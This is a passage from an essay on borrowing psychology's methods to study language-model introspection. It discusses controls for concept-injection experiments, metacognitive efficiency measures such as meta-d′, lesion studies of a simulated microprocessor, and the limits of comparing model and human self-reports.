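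The same caution applies when researchers disable the components that help a model understand Sally's beliefs and then test its self-reports. They should repeat the test with new questions and compare the damage with that caused by random lesions of the same size. They could also patch activations between intact runs to find out what information the components normally carry.

### What has been worth borrowing

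Some critics argue that researchers have borrowed too little from psychology, because Nisbett and Wilson's case depended on an observer control that concept injection experiments often leave out. The complaint doesn't apply to all research on models, since Binder and colleagues, among others, used a second model as the observer. But such controls have been valuable enough to justify wider use. In Li and colleagues' study, for instance, closely related models described Llama's features as well as Llama did, which a test of Llama alone would not have shown.

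Other borrowed controls have been just as useful. Asking unrelated questions showed when an injection had merely made a model more likely to answer yes, and forced-choice tests detected information that yes-or-no answers had missed. Singh and colleagues drew on research on human metacognition for their input-only classifiers and obsessive prompts. These tools work because they compare explanations that predict different results, and a model doesn't have to resemble a person in other ways for that comparison to be valid.

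The critics also recommend measuring metacognitive efficiency, which is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, given how good she is at the task. The correction matters because someone who sees a light clearly has better evidence to base her confidence on than someone who barely sees it. Psychologists calculate meta-d′, the sensitivity an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings, and divide it by the person's actual sensitivity:

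M = meta-d′ / d′

If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.4, M is 0.7. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a value of 1 means confidence captures all the evidence behind the decision. A value above 1 means confidence also uses other information.

Servajean and Servajean found values from about 0.65 to 0.90 for their three models on tasks with two possible answers. They compared M with a common measure, AUC2, which is the chance that a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one. AUC2 was higher when the task was easier for the model. It was higher for DeepSeek's confidence about whether sentences were positive than for Mistral's confidence about whether sentences came from speech or writing, but M was higher for Mistral's.

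The ratio M doesn't suit every task. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, withdrew earlier estimates of M for open-ended trivia questions, which don't involve a choice between two alternatives. If researchers treat "right" and "wrong" as the alternatives, they calculate d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of answers and confidence levels, so M is always close to 1.

Cacioli now measures the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

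(information that confidence gives about correctness) / (total uncertainty about correctness)

The base version of Llama 3 8B answered 48% of questions correctly, so there was almost one bit of uncertainty about whether each answer was correct. Knowing its confidence removed 30% of that uncertainty. Gemma 2 9B was right more often, on 63% of questions, but knowing its confidence removed only 15% of the uncertainty.

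Neither measure shows that a model monitors itself, because the evidence behind an answer can also determine its confidence without any second-order process. Meta-d′ could be useful for concept injection if the model first reports whether a concept was injected and then rates its confidence. It wouldn't help with Ferrara's Qwen2.5 7B, which gave the same yes-or-no answer every time. The model's d′ can't be calculated, or is zero after the usual correction, so M has no meaningful value even though its confidence contained some information about the intervention.

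### Proof that a mechanism is possible

A model can show that a mechanism is possible even if people don't use it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald propose using models as a testbed for possible mechanisms of introspection. They compare injection detection with their reading of Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. In both, a system registers that something is unusual and then confabulates what it was.

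Gemma's circuit shows that detection can be largely separate from identification. This doesn't mean that brains separate the two, but anyone who claims that a person couldn't know that something had disturbed her thinking without knowing what it was would have to explain why a brain can't do what Gemma does.

Plaut and Shallice's networks also show that crossed deficits in patients don't by themselves prove that the patients' brains have separate modules. This would be true even if the networks were nothing like brains.

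### Tests of research methods

Researchers can also test whether a method recovers a known answer by applying it to an artificial system. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Engineers know how the chip works at every level, from its transistors to the programs it runs. Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 transistors as the chip started up three video games.

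Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three games still started. In 1,565 cases the removal had no effect, and in 1,560 it stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and are not specific to any game, so a researcher who called one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be mistaken.

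Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors' activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they weren't directly involved in setting it. A statistical method for tracing influence between parts of the chip found some real connections but missed how the accumulator, which stores the results of arithmetic, affects the other registers. The methods found a lot of structure but didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

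Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains because the two differ in many ways. But they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on a brain, which is harder to study. A method's failure on a known system is therefore a reason to distrust it elsewhere, though success would be only a first step towards trusting it.

Psychologists could use models to test their own methods. Suppose researchers train a model to prefer quiet flats and confirm, by changing its internal states, that its reports depend on the same stored preference as its choices. An observer could guess that preference from common sense, so the reports would fail Nisbett and Wilson's stricter test of awareness even though they were grounded. Researchers could train a second model to make the same choices but learn its description of them separately. Psychologists could then judge many such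 models from their choices and reports alone, and the researchers could measure how often the psychologists mistook grounded reports for confabulation or the reverse.

Researchers could also test how often regression identifies the largest weight. They could take 27 choices from a model with nine known weights, as many choices as Farber had from each person, and compare the regression's answer with the known one.

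### Claims that people work the same way

Showing that people and models share a mechanism takes much more evidence, and even a difference between them can be hard to interpret. Roll and colleagues set weights to zero in five models with about 1 billion parameters and scored more than 112,000 outputs for symptoms of aphasia. The full range of symptoms appeared, but mostly in different proportions from those in patients. They conclude that human aphasia depends on how people learn and process language and isn't an inevitable result of damage to a system that uses language.

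The results give good reason to doubt that all damaged language systems fail alike. They are weaker evidence about why people have the symptoms they do, because deleting random weights may not resemble a stroke and the models had never learned to speak aloud. All five models were also small and came from only three families.

Similar behaviour doesn't establish a shared mechanism. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that models' answers departed from people's when small changes of wording greatly altered a question's meaning. This was true even of Centaur, a model trained on people's responses in psychology experiments. A model that matches people on familiar questions may therefore answer new ones differently.

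If people notice disturbances in their thinking through a general alarm like Gemma's, different disturbances should produce a common signal in the brain, and that signal should appear before people can say what changed. Weakening it should make people less likely to notice a disturbance but have much less effect on their ability to name its content when told that there was one. Researchers would also need to test these predictions against other explanations, such as that people infer a disturbance from how unfamiliar a thought seems, and rule out that the model resembles people only because it learned from human text.

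Research on animals has faced a similar problem. Monkeys that can decline a memory test do better on the tests they accept, which suggests that they know when they remember. Critics proposed explanations in which the monkeys do not monitor their own memory. Singh and colleagues write that progress required neural as well as behavioural evidence. They consider models easier to study in this respect because researchers can observe the whole computation.

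Some questions about self-reports would remain even with a complete record of the brain. Researchers can check whether a person noticed a metal plate getting hotter, but they have no independent measure of how much it hurt, because they calibrate brain-scan software against people's own reports. They also have no independent measure of how vivid a mental image is.

Researchers might eventually show that when the models in Szeider's experiment use the word "frustrated", their use of it depends on a state that repeated rejections cause. The reports would then be grounded in that state, but this wouldn't show that the models felt frustrated, and Szeider doesn't claim that they did. Researchers also couldn't use such a model to check how accurately people report frustration, since they would have no measure of the feeling in either models or people.
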